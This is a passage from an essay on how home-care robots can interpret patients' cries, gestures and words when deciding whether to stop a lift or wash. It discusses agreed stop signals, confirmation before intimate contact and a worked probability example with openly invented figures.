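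This objection is decisive if the patient says "stop", but less so if they only cry out. In its 2009 guide to consent, the UK's Department of Health said that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain and not a withdrawal of consent. It advised a human version of pause-and-ask, in which practitioners stop if possible, find out what is wrong, and continue if the patient still consents. If the patient has explained beforehand what a cry will mean, the practitioner already knows part of what they would need to ask.

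A robot can follow a patient's instruction to "keep going even if I cry out", because this changes how it interprets a cue and the patient can still command it to stop. After a loud cry, it could keep going while saying "tell me to stop if you want to". It should refuse "keep going even if I say stop", unless the patient has another way to stop it.

The instruction should also expire at the end of the session, so the patient has to give it again. It should not apply to someone with dementia who no longer remembers giving it.

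### Signals reserved for stopping

In some activities where ordinary protest is unreliable or impossible, people agree in advance on a signal that they use only to stop. A patient in an MRI scanner holds a rubber ball to squeeze, because the machine is too loud for normal conversation. Dentists often ask patients to raise a hand if they need a break, because patients can't talk clearly during drilling. In sadomasochistic role play, "no" and "stop" can be part of the performance, so partners choose a safeword, such as "red", that would not otherwise come up.

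Squeezing the MRI ball sounds an alarm for the operator, who talks to the patient and can then end the scan, so the squeeze is a request for attention. A safeword, by contrast, ends the activity, and many people use a second word, such as "yellow", to ask their partner to slow down. A robot's user needs to know which kind of signal they have, because someone who expects a squeeze to stop the robot will be alarmed if it only prompts a question.

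When people agree on a signal reserved for stopping, the other person can discount ordinary protest. If a dental patient has agreed to raise a hand to stop, the dentist can reasonably continue when the patient groans but keeps the hand down. The patient can raise the hand without having to explain or argue, and can groan without worrying that the dentist will take it as a request to stop.

A robot can reasonably discount protest only if the person can produce the stop signal when they need it. In the earlier example, a gasp or grimace raised the probability that the user wanted to stop to 0.11. Suppose the user also holds a ball that they would squeeze in 90 per cent of the cases in which they wanted to stop, and never by accident. If they gasp without squeezing, the probability falls to about 0.01, and the robot should continue. If they could squeeze in only 80 per cent of those cases, the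 probability would be just over 0.02, and the robot should pause. With these figures, the stop signal has to work in at least about five cases out of six before the robot can ignore a gasp.

Relying only on an agreed stop signal demands a lot of somebody in pain. People can forget a safeword, lose their grip or freeze with fear, and their partners may then discount their other protests when they matter most. Sensible partners still stop if something looks wrong, even without the safeword. Similarly, a robot should respond to a collapse or an unexpected force even if the user hasn't squeezed the ball that signals it to stop.

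One solution is to let people signal a stop by ceasing to do something. Role-play partners who can't speak sometimes hold an object and drop it to stop the scene. Releasing an enabling switch stops a robot in the same way, though the switch doesn't suit people with a weak grip.

A care robot should rarely treat "stop" as ordinary protest and reserve another word for the actual command. Few people say "stop" during a lift without meaning it, and a visitor won't know which word the household has chosen. A reserved signal should normally be an additional way to stop the robot. The user can then tell the robot to ignore gasps and groans and still stop it by saying "stop".

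### Confirmation before intimate contact

China's planned ethics standard for humanoid robots would apply in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). 周 and 张 describe active confirmation before intimate contact, which would presumably prevent a robot from treating a calm face or a lack of protest as permission. That fits the decision rule, which requires far better evidence for starting than for stopping.

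The industry ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on its plan to draw up the standard, so the details may change. The published descriptions do not define intimate contact. A hug clearly seems to qualify, and washing someone probably should, but helping them out of a chair is harder to classify. If a robot had to ask before every touch while washing someone, the person would soon say yes without listening. One confirmation before the wash, and another before the robot moves to a more private part of the body, would probably protect people better.

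The standard would also have to let people withdraw their confirmation. In 2011, in *R. v. J.A.*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that people can't consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious, because they have to be able to withdraw consent at any point. Washing is different, since carers sometimes have to wash unconscious patients, but the court's reasoning is a good guide for patients who are awake. If they agree to be washed, the robot should continue only while they are still able to tell it to stop.

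### What the care robot should do

The user being helped to stand has gasped, looked away, raised a palm and said "keep going" in a strained voice. Suppose that 5 per cent of users want to stop at this point in the lift. The table shows how each signal changes the probability that this user wants to stop. It uses invented figures for how much more common each signal is among users who want to stop than among those who don't.

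| Signal | How many times as common among users who want to stop | Probability after this signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gasp | 2 | 10% |
| Averted gaze | 1.2 | 11% |
| Strained voice | 1.5 | 16% |
| The words "keep going" | 0.1 | 2% |
| Raised palm | 10 | 16% |

The calculation treats the signals as independent, as Jeon and colleagues do when they combine several kinds of feedback. That assumption is doubtful here because the effort of standing up could cause both the gasp and the strained voice, in which case the robot would count the same evidence twice. Without the strained voice, the final figure would fall to 11 per cent.

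Before the user raises a palm, the probability is about 1.9 per cent, just below the 2 per cent threshold. The user's words outweigh the gasp, the gaze and the strain, so the robot should continue, though more slowly. Once the palm is up, the probability is far above the threshold, and the robot should pause if it can hold the user safely.

The robot should then ask, "Shall I carry on, or lower you back into the chair?" This is better than "Are you all right?", which people tend to answer with "fine" out of politeness. It also gives the user a specific alternative to continuing, so the robot doesn't have to guess what they want instead. If they answer "carry on", the robot should do so even if their palm is still up, because they have chosen between two options they understand, and the hand may only be there for balance. If they want to go down, the robot should lower them. If they don't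 answer, it should bring them to a safe position and call someone.

A user who finds these pauses tiresome could say before the next lift, "I always gasp, and I put my hand up to steady myself. Don't stop for either." The robot should agree only if the user has another stop signal they can give during a lift, such as a button under the other hand, and it should ask them to press the button once before lifting. If the button slips out of reach halfway up, the agreement no longer holds, and the robot should pause for a raised palm again.
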